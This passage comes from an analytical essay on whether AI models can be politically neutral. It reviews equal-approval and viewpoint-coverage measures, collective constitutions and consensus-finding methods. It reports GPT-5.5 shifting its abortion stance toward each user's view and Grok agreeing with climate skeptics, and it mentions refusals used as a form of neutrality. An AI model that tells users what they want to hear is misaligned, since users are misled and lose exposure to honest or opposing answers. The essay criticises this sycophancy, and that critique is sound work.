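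Fisher and colleagues also argue that the political spectrum has no neutral point, because a moderate view is a political position too. That is a good objection to an assistant that recommends a compromise, such as legal abortion up to 15 weeks, but a weaker objection to the two-paragraph answer, which doesn't recommend anything.

They also think an assistant cannot become neutral by staying silent, because inaction favors the stronger side. When other countries stay out of a war, for instance, the stronger army usually benefits. This premise is harder to dismiss, but it is about effects, so it is mainly a problem for people who think neutrality requires equal effects.

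Their last theoretical premise is that nobody could confirm that an assistant was neutral, because the consequences of an action are uncertain and the intentions behind it are hidden. This applies to the first two meanings of neutrality, but anyone can check the other two with a word count or a survey.

Both technical premises are true of current models. Training data and human raters introduce biases, and a model's answers vary, so one that is balanced on average can still give a particular user a slanted answer. But Fisher and colleagues describe removing bias completely as an unsolved research challenge, which is a weaker claim than calling it impossible.

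Together, the premises make a good case that an assistant can't be neutral in every sense at once. They don't rule out neutrality in one chosen sense, and Fisher and colleagues concede that specific forms may be possible for people who accept the values behind them. Their practical advice doesn't require every form to be impossible. They draw on the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and propose eight ways to approximate it.

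| Technique | What happens | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refusal | The assistant declines to answer | Users may miss information they need, such as what their rights are |
| Avoidance | It gives related information instead of an answer | It can frustrate users or hint at a view |
| Reasonable pluralism | It presents all reasonable viewpoints | Answers get long, and someone has to define "reasonable" |
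| Output transparency | It labels a slanted answer as slanted | The answer can still influence people |
| Uniform neutrality | It treats all users and similar topics alike | The shared answer may be slanted |
| Reflective neutrality | It mirrors each user's own politics | Users meet fewer opposing views |
| System transparency | The developer publishes the model's leanings | The leanings remain |
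| Neutrality through diversity | Many models with different leanings compete | Most current models lean the same way |

Fisher and colleagues rated each technique on five qualities, including fairness, or impartial treatment of all viewpoints. By their ratings, output transparency, reflective neutrality and system transparency all lack it. Fisher and colleagues define neutrality as impartiality, so it is odd to call these three techniques approximations of it. The techniques seem more like ways to cope with a biased assistant.

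Reflective neutrality is the most doubtful of the eight. GPT-5.5 came close to it in Timoneda's audit, where its position on abortion shifted towards each user's. In *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026) argue that such a system can look pluralistic when researchers combine its answers to all users, even though each user hears only agreement. They think an assistant should make disagreement visible in the conversation, and should change its position when a user gives a reason but not when the user merely insists.

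Refusal is neutral only if the assistant refuses both sides equally often. *Clash of Languages* (2026), which compared models' political writing in different languages, found 2.86 times as many refusals to write against a position as to write for it.

Fisher and colleagues recommend different techniques for different questions. They suggest a plain answer for a person who asks where to vote, and usually several viewpoints for a person who asks for an opinion on a political issue. When they tested four models, GPT-4o gave several viewpoints in 99.3% of its answers to opinion questions, while DeepSeek's R1 took a side without disclosing it in about 21%. GPT-4o also graded the answers, including its own, so its near-perfect score deserves some caution.

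### Maximum equal approval

Stray and colleagues turned equal acceptance into a testable definition of neutrality. Stray proposed an earlier version in 2025 and called it maximum equal approval. The neutral answer is the one both sides approve of most equally, among answers that nobody can make more acceptable to one side without losing approval from the other.

Their main argument, which draws on research about mediation, is that neutrality exists so that people on both sides of a conflict can trust the same source. Stray adds that treating two sides equally means giving the people equal respect, and doesn't imply that their ideas are equally good.

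To find the neutral answer, researchers first ask people on each side to rate several candidate answers, which gives each answer two approval scores between 0 and 1. They then discard any answer if another one does at least as well with both sides and better with one of them. The remaining answers form the Pareto frontier, a term from economics. On the frontier, pleasing one side more always means pleasing the other less. Finally, they choose the answer on the frontier with the smallest gap between its scores:

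neutral answer = the answer on the frontier with the smallest |approval from side 1 − approval from side 2|

If approval can change in very small steps, and each side has some answers that it likes more than the other side does, the frontier crosses the line of equal approval at exactly one point. It can't cross twice, because one side's approval falls as the other's rises along the frontier. In practice, researchers can compare only the answers they have tested, and someone might still write a better one.

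Stray and colleagues tried this on 20 American issues, with ten questions from Reddit for each. The questions ranged from neutral to loaded, such as "Why isn't affirmative action racist?" Each question got eight answers, 1,600 in all. Five of the eight were the default answers of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Llama. GPT also wrote one answer for each side and a balanced one, which condensed both sides' arguments and began with each side half the time.

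Each of the 7,434 participants stated a position on four issues and rated one answer per issue, without knowing which model had written it. They rated each answer on seven statements, such as "This AI response is fair", which produced 208,152 ratings. The researchers published the ratings as a dataset called PARETO.

The main results use the statement "I approve of this AI response". "Strongly disagree" counts as 0, "agree" as 0.75 and "strongly agree" as 1.

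| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.12 |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.01 |
| GPT, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| GPT, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.28 |

Grok's default answers and the balanced ones have the same small gap in approval between the two sides, but both sides rate the balanced answers 0.08 higher. Equal approval is therefore not enough by itself, since an answer that everybody hated would also have it.

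GPT's default answers fail only because of the gap between liberals and conservatives. They are on the Pareto frontier on these averages, since liberals slightly prefer them to the balanced answers. Switching to balanced answers would lower the liberal average by 0.03 and raise the conservative average by 0.08. A liberal could fairly ask why they should accept that change. Stray and colleagues answer that people who didn't know which side they would be on would choose equal treatment, and that a source loses its purpose once one side stops trusting it.

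Results for individual issues are similar. The balanced answers were on the frontier for 17 of the 20 issues and were the most equal answers on it for 12. Grok's default answers were on the frontier for one issue. But the balanced answers' average of 0.68 is slightly below "agree", so people found them more acceptable than admirable. Only about 19 people rated each of the 1,600 answers, so the study is much better evidence about types of answer than about any particular answer.

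Both conservatives and liberals also gave balanced answers only about 0.06, or 8%, less approval than answers that argued their own side. Stray and colleagues think partisans might therefore be willing to use a balanced assistant. That may be optimistic, because their participants never had to choose between products. When He and colleagues let people choose between a left-wing and a right-wing fact-checker, most liberals and most conservatives picked the one from their own side.

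The average also hides some large losses. Conservatives' approval fell by 26% on abortion, and liberals' fell by 14% on moving police money to social services. Both sides had paragraphs of the same length, so the researchers attribute these drops to people who disapproved of including the other side at all. Someone who believes abortion kills a child may read a paragraph defending it much as others would read a defense of murder. Fairness ratings fell by no more than 2% on average across the 20 issues, so many people apparently recognize an answer as fair even when they like it less.

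### Counting viewpoints instead of sides

An answer that satisfies two sides can still leave out many people's views. *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measures this with the OvertonScore, named after the "Overton window", the range of opinions that a society considers reasonable.

The researchers recruited 1,208 Americans and gave each person three of 60 questions. Participants wrote down their own views, voted on statements by other participants, and rated from 1 to 5 how well the answers of eight models represented them. The researchers then grouped people who had voted alike and treated each group as a viewpoint. An answer covers a viewpoint if the group's average rating for it is at least 4.

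OvertonScore = the average, over all questions, of (viewpoints covered ÷ viewpoints found)

They found six viewpoints on gun control. An answer that represented only the people who wanted stricter laws (61% of participants) and those with a particular mixed position (5%) would score 0.33, because it covers two of the six viewpoints. A second version of the score weights each viewpoint by how many people hold it and would give the same answer about 0.66.

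The models scored between 0.35 and 0.41. Counting a viewpoint as covered if any of the eight models represented it would raise the score to only 0.69.

OvertonScore and maximum equal approval can favor different answers. Suppose someone adds a third paragraph to an answer on the death penalty, for people who would keep the penalty only for terrorists. The answer's OvertonScore would rise if those people now felt represented, but its approval could fall on both sides if other readers found it too long or disliked the addition. Stray and colleagues consider it an advantage of their measure, maximum equal approval, that it takes these negative reactions into account.

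A developer could also raise coverage by adding views that hardly anyone holds. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends pairing coverage with validity, the share of an answer's views that people support. An answer that gave all six real viewpoints on gun control and six invented ones would have full coverage but only 50% validity.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues also compared their scores with the perceived slant that Westwood, Grimmer and Hall had measured. Models that covered more viewpoints tended to look more slanted, with a correlation of −0.41 between coverage and perceived neutrality. This might mean that answers look neutral partly because they leave viewpoints out. But the comparison included only seven models, so the correlation could easily be due to chance.

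### When one side is wrong

An AI system would mislead people if it gave equal space to both sides on whether vaccines cause autism, because the evidence overwhelmingly shows that they don't. Fisher and colleagues call this danger "both-sidesism" and list it among the drawbacks of presenting several viewpoints.

Stray and colleagues mostly avoided the problem by choosing questions about values. For example, they asked about carbon taxes rather than whether the climate is changing. Their results are therefore no evidence that people would or should approve of a balanced answer to a factual question.

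Value questions still involve facts. The paragraph against a carbon tax could deny that the planet is warming, and the paragraph for the death penalty could say that it certainly deters murder. Stray and colleagues expect readers on the other side to mark down such claims. Some participants objected to hearing both sides even on questions of value, and one wrote about school vouchers that "There are not two sides of this coin". Such complaints were rare, at roughly one for every 250 readings. People strongly disliked only 4% of the balanced answers they read, and about a tenth of their explanations for those dislikes mentioned false balance. Such complaints would surely be more common if the answers were about vaccines.

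Another approach is to give views space in proportion to their standing. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), which used AI models to judge two online encyclopedias, defines a neutral article partly as one that presents significant viewpoints proportionally and doesn't exaggerate fringe ones. This works well for vaccines if "proportionally" means in proportion to the evidence. It works less well for the death penalty, where allocating space by public opinion would give supporters more than opponents just because there are more of them.

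Stray suggests that an assistant needn't normally hedge about the shape of the earth, but should include the best arguments for a flat earth when the user believes in one. He hopes the better arguments will persuade the user, and thinks leaving out the user's view would be disrespectful. The assistant would then give different people different accounts of a plain fact. This isn't as bad as Grok's agreement with some climate skeptics, because the flat-earther would also get the evidence for a round earth. But it would be simpler to give everyone who asks the same explanation of why the flat-earth arguments fail.

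An assistant could also give a single account of the best available evidence and balance only the arguments about values. On the death penalty, it would say that research on deterrence is inconclusive and then give each side's view of what justice requires. Some facts are unwelcome to one side, so the company would have to accept that this approach would sometimes lower that side's approval.

### Balance and the status quo

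Hall worries that neutral answers favor the status quo. Stray and colleagues cite the legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon for a more radical criticism, that treating two sides identically when one oppresses the other keeps things as they are. Even a bare fact can seem to support existing policy. In an example from Fisher and colleagues, a user asks how much of a budget should go to schools, and the assistant's reply that the current share is 30% sounds like an endorsement of that figure.

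Stray and colleagues reply that less powerful groups are often smaller, and that equal approval gives a small side as much weight as a large one. This is often true, but in a dispute over taxing the wealthy, the smaller side may well include the wealthy. They also argue that people disagree about which side has more power. That is a good reason not to let a company decide which side does, but it doesn't show that the sides are equally powerful.

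The best reply from defenders of neutrality is that if an assistant openly favored the weaker side, the stronger side would stop using it. The two sides would then get their information from different sources, which would make every other dispute harder to settle. Someone who thinks the existing law is a grave injustice may still find neutrality too patient a response.

The objection doesn't consistently favor one party. Conservatives want change on birthright citizenship and school vouchers, while liberals want it on the minimum wage and the Electoral College. A balanced answer also helps reformers more than silence does, because it presents the case for a change to readers who had never considered it.

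### Who decides what is contested

Before an assistant can balance views on a question, someone has to decide that the question is open and which views to include. Stray and colleagues chose their 20 issues by hand, using earlier research and national surveys. Fisher and colleagues thought that 48 statements based on the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights needed no balancing, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave several viewpoints on 69% of them. Whether that was a mistake depends on how settled one thinks universal rights are.

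Experts could decide what counts as a neutral answer. For *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), researchers interviewed senior experts to write rules for neutrality. The rules closely follow the editorial norms of government agencies, political institutions and major news organizations. The paper acknowledges that reasonable people can disagree about where to draw the lines. But a critic who distrusts those institutions has little reason to trust the rules.

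Philosophers often limit neutrality to views that are compatible with justice. Patten, for instance, excludes views that are hostile to other people's freedom to direct their own lives. This limit easily excludes neo-Nazi views, but it doesn't settle how to treat views on abortion, because supporters of abortion rights think their opponents would deny women that freedom, and opponents think supporters would deny a child its life.

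Stray and colleagues suggest choosing which views an answer represents by how many people hold them. If an answer has room for four positions and the population is 1,000, any group of at least 250 people with sufficiently similar views would be guaranteed representation. No official or executive would have to rule on whether a view is reasonable. The method would also admit any falsehood that a quarter of the population believes, although Stray and colleagues would still exclude some views, such as incitement to imminent violence. Stray warned in 2025 that someone could make a fringe view look popular by planting text in a model's training data.

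People can also lose out within their own side. On abortion, the study grouped people who would ban it in all cases with those who would ban it in most. In a side of 100 people, for example, 80 might allow an exception for rape and 20 might not.

| Approval of | The 80 | The 20 | Whole side |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer A | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| Answer B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

If the other side likes both answers equally, answer B isn't on the Pareto frontier, because answer A has a higher average. Yet most of the 20 would probably say that answer A doesn't represent them. Researchers could treat the 20 as a third side, since the definition works for more than two groups. But each additional group makes it harder to find an answer with high approval from every group, and Stray thinks the practical limit may be as few as three to five. OvertonScore would show that answer A had left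 a group out, if the researchers' method identified the 20 as a separate viewpoint. A developer would therefore do better to use both measures.

### Approval as a guide to truth

People can approve of a false answer. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite research in which human raters sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with the user to a correct one that contradicted the user.

Asking both sides makes this less likely. A death penalty supporter might enjoy an exaggerated claim about deterrence, but an opponent would probably object, and the answer would lose approval on that side. Stray and colleagues therefore expect their criterion to push models towards factual answers, though they say this still needs testing.

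Asking people on both sides whether they approve of an answer exposes an error only if the error hurts one side and people on that side notice it. A balanced answer on gun control could misstate what a law requires without gun owners or their opponents noticing. Both sides might also prefer an answer that omits a fact embarrassing to them. A developer would have to check accuracy separately, as election researchers already do, and reject inaccurate answers before asking people whether they approve.

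## Finding values that opposing groups can share

Maximum equal approval compares existing answers. Before any answers are written, a company could ask people with opposed politics what rules an assistant should follow, then train it on the rules they share. Anthropic, OpenAI and a few research groups have tried versions of this since 2023, mostly with 500 to 1,000 people at a time.

### What opponents would have to agree on

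The most hopeful idea is that political opponents hold the same values without noticing. The NORC survey gives this some support, since both parties endorsed the same general values. The idea's weakest premise is that people who endorse the same word mean the same thing by it. Both sides in the Colorado dispute over AI in hiring could sincerely say they wanted fairness, even if they defined it differently.

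The philosopher John Rawls thought a society could rely on an overlapping consensus, in which people with different religions and philosophies support the same principles, each for their own reasons. A Baptist and an atheist might both want a rule that an assistant must not pressure anyone about religion, the Baptist because he believes faith is worthless unless it is free, and the atheist because she believes religion is a private matter. Neither has to give up a belief, and the agreement should last longer than a truce because each would keep the rule even if their own side became strong enough to ignore the other.

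Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, applied this idea to AI in 2020 and considered human rights as a possible basis for such a consensus. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) quotes his view that the task is to find principles that "are widely held to be fair", rather than to find "the true moral theory" and program it into machines.

People who accept a principle for different reasons may well apply it differently. Suppose an atheist and a Baptist both accept a rule that AI assistants should not pressure people, and a 15-year-old asks an assistant whether she should leave her parents' church. The atheist may think the rule requires the assistant to help her decide for herself. The Baptist may think that helping her do so without mentioning her parents is the pressure the rule forbids.

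Opposing groups could also agree on a procedure for choosing an AI system's values without agreeing on the values themselves. People often accept results they dislike, as losing voters do after an election, if the process gave nobody an arbitrary advantage. This approach requires no agreement about religion or abortion, but it depends on the losers still accepting the procedure when they think the result is seriously wrong.

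### Whether people would accept losing

*Reflection Mechanisms as an Alignment Target* (Hobbhahn, 2022) reports a survey that tested this assumption. About 1,000 American online workers rated seven ways of arriving at a good social policy on a moral question. These included democracy, a debate between well-intentioned experts, thinking about the issue for a very long time, and doing what one's friends and family agree with.

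The respondents then imagined a future society of extremely intelligent, well-educated and well-meaning people, in which each method led to the opposite of their own view on abortion. For every method except friends and family, they still leaned on average towards agreeing that the result would be good policy.

This deference is surprising, given that more than 80% thought they were unlikely to change their minds on a moral belief within ten years. But most of them also expected the methods to produce results closer to their own views, which made it easier to promise to accept those results. Those who expected this more strongly tended to like the methods more. The sample also wasn't representative of the country, and people tend to agree with survey statements in general.

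The researchers then ran a second survey to stress-test their finding. Support weakened when the decision-makers held moral or political beliefs opposite to the respondent's. This is much closer to the situation of a conservative who hears that a San Francisco company has run a fair process.

The first survey didn't mention AI, but a later one, conducted before the release of ChatGPT, did. *Aligned with who* summarizes how respondents to the later survey ranked possible instructions for an AI system. Their top choice was for the AI to consider many outcomes and choose the best one for society. Asking a wide range of people what they want ranked lower, and following the wishes of the company that made it ranked last. The top choice doesn't specify whose idea of "best" the AI would use, which may be why so many people could like it.

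### A constitution from 1,000 Americans

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organization, trained a model using a list of principles from the public instead of the list Anthropic's employees had written. They used Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic was already using, in which a model compares two possible answers and picks the one that better fits a written principle. Those choices then serve as ratings in preference training.

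A survey company recruited 1,002 adults who matched the American population in age, gender, income and region. Participants had to say they had discussed generative AI with friends or family in the past month and had read news about it in the past four months. Anthropic's own account, *Collective Constitutional AI*, explains that people in trial runs without this screening were confused and submitted off-topic statements.

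The screening probably selected participants who were more interested in technology than the average American. Huang and colleagues assumed that it wouldn't bias the sample much, because 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by March 2023. But many people who have heard of a product haven't read about it or discussed it.

Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own, but can't reply to one another. The researchers started with 21 statements. Participants added 1,127 more and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 each. Moderators removed duplicate, nonsensical, hateful, irrelevant or technically impossible statements, which left 275. The average participant therefore voted on no more than about a seventh of the remaining statements, and nobody was asked to approve the finished list.

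Software then identified two groups of people who had voted alike, with 708 and 386 members before the researchers removed invalid entries. It is unknown whether these groups matched the political parties. The researchers hadn't used party to select the sample, and they chose not to compare the groups' demographics, partly for privacy. The 65 to 35 split doesn't resemble the nearly even division between Republicans and Democrats, so each group may well have contained many of both.

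### How group-aware consensus works

The researchers ranked the statements by group-aware consensus, a score that is high only when every opinion group tends to agree. With two groups, A and B:

group-aware consensus = share of A who agree × share of B who agree

The score runs from 0 to 1, and a "pass" lowers it just as a "disagree" does. The first two statements below would both win an ordinary majority vote. The column for all voters uses the group sizes from the experiment.

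| Group A agrees | Group B agrees | All voters | Score | Included? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49 | No |
| 90% | 20% | 65% | 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.18 | No |
| 90% | 85% | 88% | 0.90 × 0.85 = 0.77 | Yes |

Multiplying the shares gives the second statement a much lower score than the first, although its overall support is only five points lower. The first statement also falls short of the cut-off, which was 0.723. A statement that both groups support equally needs about 85% support in each to pass.

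Huang and colleagues chose that cut-off only to match Anthropic's own constitution, in which they counted 95 distinct ideas. They took the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95 ideas. If Anthropic's constitution had contained more ideas, the public one would have included more disputed statements.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule. This is misleading because the score gives the smaller group a veto, but it is a reasonable description for people who don't form a group of their own. If the members of a small religious minority are scattered across both groups, a statement can pass even if they all vote against it.

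Finally, the researchers merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions that begin "Choose the response that", which produced 75 principles.

### What the public constitution left out

Two of the statements that failed for lack of consensus took opposite sides of an old argument. Under one, the AI would put the common good ahead of individual preferences or rights; under the other, it would put personal responsibility and liberty ahead of collective welfare. The process revealed a division that the researchers had reason to expect. It didn't suppress an idea from the public, because the researchers had written both statements themselves as starting examples.

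Another statement, that AI should not be trained with the principles of DEI, failed because too few people agreed with it overall. Two years later, Trump's order used DEI as its main example of ideological bias. The low score doesn't show that participants supported DEI, since some may have thought it was irrelevant to chatbots. But a conservative could fairly point out that the final list includes a principle that the AI should encourage acceptance of people of every race, religion and sexual orientation, and has no comparable principle about merit.

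About half of the ideas in Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* overlap with those in the company's own constitution. The public version puts more weight on objectivity and on people with disabilities. Under one principle, the AI should provide "balanced and objective information that reflects all sides of a situation". Other principles are so vague that they are hard to disagree with, such as the instruction to choose the answer with "the most good qualities".

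Huang and colleagues then trained two small models that differed only in their constitutions. The models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics. The model with the public constitution showed less stereotyping in all nine categories of a social bias test, including disability.

The public model's political leaning barely changed. On questions from Pew surveys, both models' answers were slightly closer to those of liberals than to those of conservatives, so a constitution that both opinion groups supported didn't remove the leftward lean. This isn't very surprising, because both models had learned from the same pretraining text and the same human ratings of helpfulness. The public model's answers were also two to three points less similar to every political group's than the other model's were, apparently because it more often declined to give an opinion.

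The clearest differences appeared in individual conversations. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained the evidence that it was real, while the other refused to answer. When asked for a very scary story about death, the public model declined and the other wrote one. The public list included a principle to choose the "least scary" response, but the people who voted for it were presumably thinking of menacing robots rather than stories that users request.

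### Advising a Christian girl about abortion

One way to look for shared values is to ask people about particular situations instead of general rules. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) did this with 500 Americans, chosen to represent the country by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three questions a chatbot might receive, including one from a self-described Christian girl who was considering an abortion and asked what she should do.

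A chatbot interviewed each participant about what the assistant should consider in its answer. If someone began with a slogan such as "Abortion is murder", it asked about choices they had made in their own lives. It then summarized each participant's value on a card. One participant wanted the assistant to help the girl find people with more wisdom and life experience, and another wanted it to support her own choice with no other agenda.

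GPT-4 then wrote short stories about a person who moves from one value to another, and participants judged whether the person had become wiser. When most agreed, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second. The resulting network, called a moral graph, had 85 values and 100 arrows. The researchers ranked the values with PageRank, which Google developed to rank web pages. In this method, an arrow from a highly ranked value counts for more than an arrow from a low-ranked one.

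89% of participants thought their value had ended up in a fair position, and three-quarters said they had gained respect for the other participants. According to *OpenAI x DFT*, the team's earlier post about the OpenAI-funded project, Republicans and Democrats came to agree on the values an assistant should use in its answer, although they disagreed about abortion itself.

If that holds up, it is the most encouraging result in this field, but the overall satisfaction figure is weak evidence for it. If 150 of the 500 participants were Republicans, all of the 55 or so dissatisfied people could have been among them, which would be more than a third of the Republicans. The researchers also left out the conflicts they couldn't resolve, about 4% of them.

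The interview also turns the belief that abortion kills a child into a value about how to counsel the mother, which is a different subject. Klingefjord and colleagues can reply that people who began with more ideological statements felt just as well represented by their cards. But one value that rose towards the top was "Informed Autonomy", and an opponent of abortion could approve of her own card and still think that an answer based on autonomy concedes the main point.

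Another weakness is that the researchers had GPT-4 write stories meant to make each change of values seem like a plausible gain in wisdom. A well-written story might persuade people that a change in either direction is wise. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They also acknowledge that they hadn't yet trained a model on the graph, so nobody knew whether Republicans and Democrats would like such a model's answers.

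### OpenAI's surveys

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) surveyed about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. Each person ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 sensitive prompts. A model then ranked the same answers according to OpenAI's Model Spec, and its rankings agreed with the participants' about 80% of the time.

The disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Agreement was high on more general matters, such as honesty about uncertainty. The 80% average is therefore weak evidence about agreement on abortion or race. It also depends on how the ranking model interpreted rules that OpenAI calls underspecified.

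OpenAI adopted some changes to its rules, postponed some and rejected others. It didn't check with the participants that the new wording matched what they had meant. It also concluded that no single default would satisfy everyone, and suggested it might eventually offer several defaults based on different values.

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset of what participants wanted from answers to 986 prompts. The dataset has two versions. The full version includes about 15 criteria per prompt, some of which contradict each other. The core version includes at most four highly rated, compatible criteria per prompt, and Hitzig and colleagues warn that it often reflects the dominant views among the participants.

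One prompt came from a manager who thinks women are too emotional to lead and wants to avoid hiring them without being sued. The full version has one criterion for a clear moral objection and another for a neutral tone that doesn't scold. The core version drops both and keeps a legal warning, a challenge to the stereotype, the business case for women leaders, and a ban on advertising jobs to men only. An assistant following all four would still have no guidance on whether to tell the manager he is doing something wrong.

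### When an AI writes the common statement

A language model can also help people look for agreement while they are still discussing a question. The best-known system is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, which Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues presented in 2024. Members of a group write down their opinions, the model drafts a statement meant to win the whole group's support, the members criticize the draft, and the model revises it. In experiments in Britain, participants preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators, and their views often moved closer together. They discussed public policy rather than how AI should behave.

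In *Computing consensus*, Connor (2026), a linguistic anthropologist at Leiden University, argues that such tools produce "illusions of consensus". Her main subject is Polis, whose developers have been experimenting with Claude. Polis calculates agreement from votes and takes no account of what the statements mean. The leader of a Dutch civic association told her that his group stopped using Polis after one attempt because it had reported a consensus among statements with no real connection. He thought people could reach consensus only by talking in person.

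One user's disappointment is weak evidence against a tool that governments have used for years, and Connor found no similar public complaint. Her conceptual point is stronger. The Americans who wrote Anthropic's public constitution never had to answer anyone who disagreed with them, so their votes show which opinions they already shared, not what they might have come to share. Huang and colleagues make a similar point when they suggest adding real discussion. But if people in a discussion converge on a draft because the model writes well, their agreement may owe as much to the model as to one another.

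### Why no voting rule satisfies every reasonable demand

Better technology can't remove another difficulty. Suppose three equally large groups rank three ways an assistant could respond when someone asks whether abortion should be legal: refuse, give a balanced answer, or give its own verdict.

| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cautious group | Refuse | Balance | Verdict |
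| Curious group | Balance | Verdict | Refuse |
| Blunt group | Verdict | Refuse | Balance |

Each of these rankings makes sense. The blunt group, for instance, wants a straight answer and prefers no answer to a heavily hedged one. Yet two of the three groups prefer refusal to balance, two prefer balance to a verdict, and two prefer a verdict to refusal. Majority voting therefore produces a cycle, and whichever policy the company picks, two-thirds of the people would prefer one particular alternative.

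In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that this problem isn't peculiar to majority voting. He considered rules that turn people's rankings of three or more options into a ranking for the whole group, and asked for these properties:

- The rule works for any combination of individual rankings and never produces a circle.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's order of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
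- No single person's ranking always decides the result.

No rule has all four properties. For example, a system that awards points for first and second place avoids circular rankings, but adding a third option can reverse the order of the other two.

The theorem doesn't strictly apply to group-aware consensus, because people approve or reject each statement separately and don't rank them. But a related problem remains, because the software forms the opinion groups from votes on all the statements, so votes on other subjects can decide whether a statement passes. If 86% of each group supports a statement, it scores 0.74 and passes. If other votes had divided the same people into two equal groups with 100% and 72% support, it would have scored 0.72 and failed, even though nobody had changed their mind about it.

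The moral graph contained a small cycle, and Klingefjord and colleagues ignored the arrows that formed it. Their choice of counting rule also affected the results. As they added more participants' judgments, "Informed Autonomy" rose under PageRank but fell slightly in a simple vote count.

Arrow's theorem means that a company can't present the result of public input simply as what the public wants, because another defensible rule for combining people's preferences might have given a different result. This doesn't make public input pointless, since elections have the same defect and people still prefer them to having no vote.

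### Agreement by leaving things out

The main criticism of all these methods is that they find agreement by discarding whatever people dispute. Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, warns that AI models may settle on "safe abstractions that avoid deciding whose interests must yield". Klingefjord and colleagues make a similar criticism of Anthropic's experiment, though not all their evidence is fair. One of the vague "shared values" they list is that AI should not give advice, a statement Anthropic had dropped because too few people agreed with it.

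The criticism is mostly right about politics. Anthropic's process removed the statements on liberty and the common good, and the core version of OpenAI's dataset excludes the question of whether to reproach the manager. In OpenAI's first survey, agreement was weakest on political content, where a shared rule would have been most useful. Huang and colleagues go too far when they conclude from the low polarization they found that public participation could "transcend partisan divides". Their participants mostly voted on whether a chatbot should be honest, kind and clear, which the parties had never been fighting about.

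Defenders can reply that a shared core is still worth having, because most people use an assistant for letters and recipes, where rules about honesty and privacy also matter. Hitzig and colleagues also tested whether removing the conflicting criteria made their dataset less accurate. They had 982 people rank new answers to 140 of the prompts and checked how well each version of the dataset predicted the rankings. The core version matched the crowd's combined order on 76% of comparisons and the full version on 75%, so removing the conflicting criteria did not measurably reduce accuracy.

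That result supports the core as a summary of participants' overall preferences, but a combined ranking can hide what a minority prefers. Individual participants chose the lower-scoring answer nearly four times in ten, whichever version the researchers used.

People can agree on a rule for handling disputes without settling them. Both opinion groups in Anthropic's experiment supported presenting all sides of a situation. That rule needs a list of the situations it applies to, and the rejected statements are a good place to start. A company could keep every statement that one group strongly supported and the other opposed, publish the votes, and train its assistant to give both views whenever a question depends on one of those statements. The two rejected statements about liberty and the common good, which otherwise give the assistant no guidance, would then lead it to balance an answer about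 compulsory vaccination.
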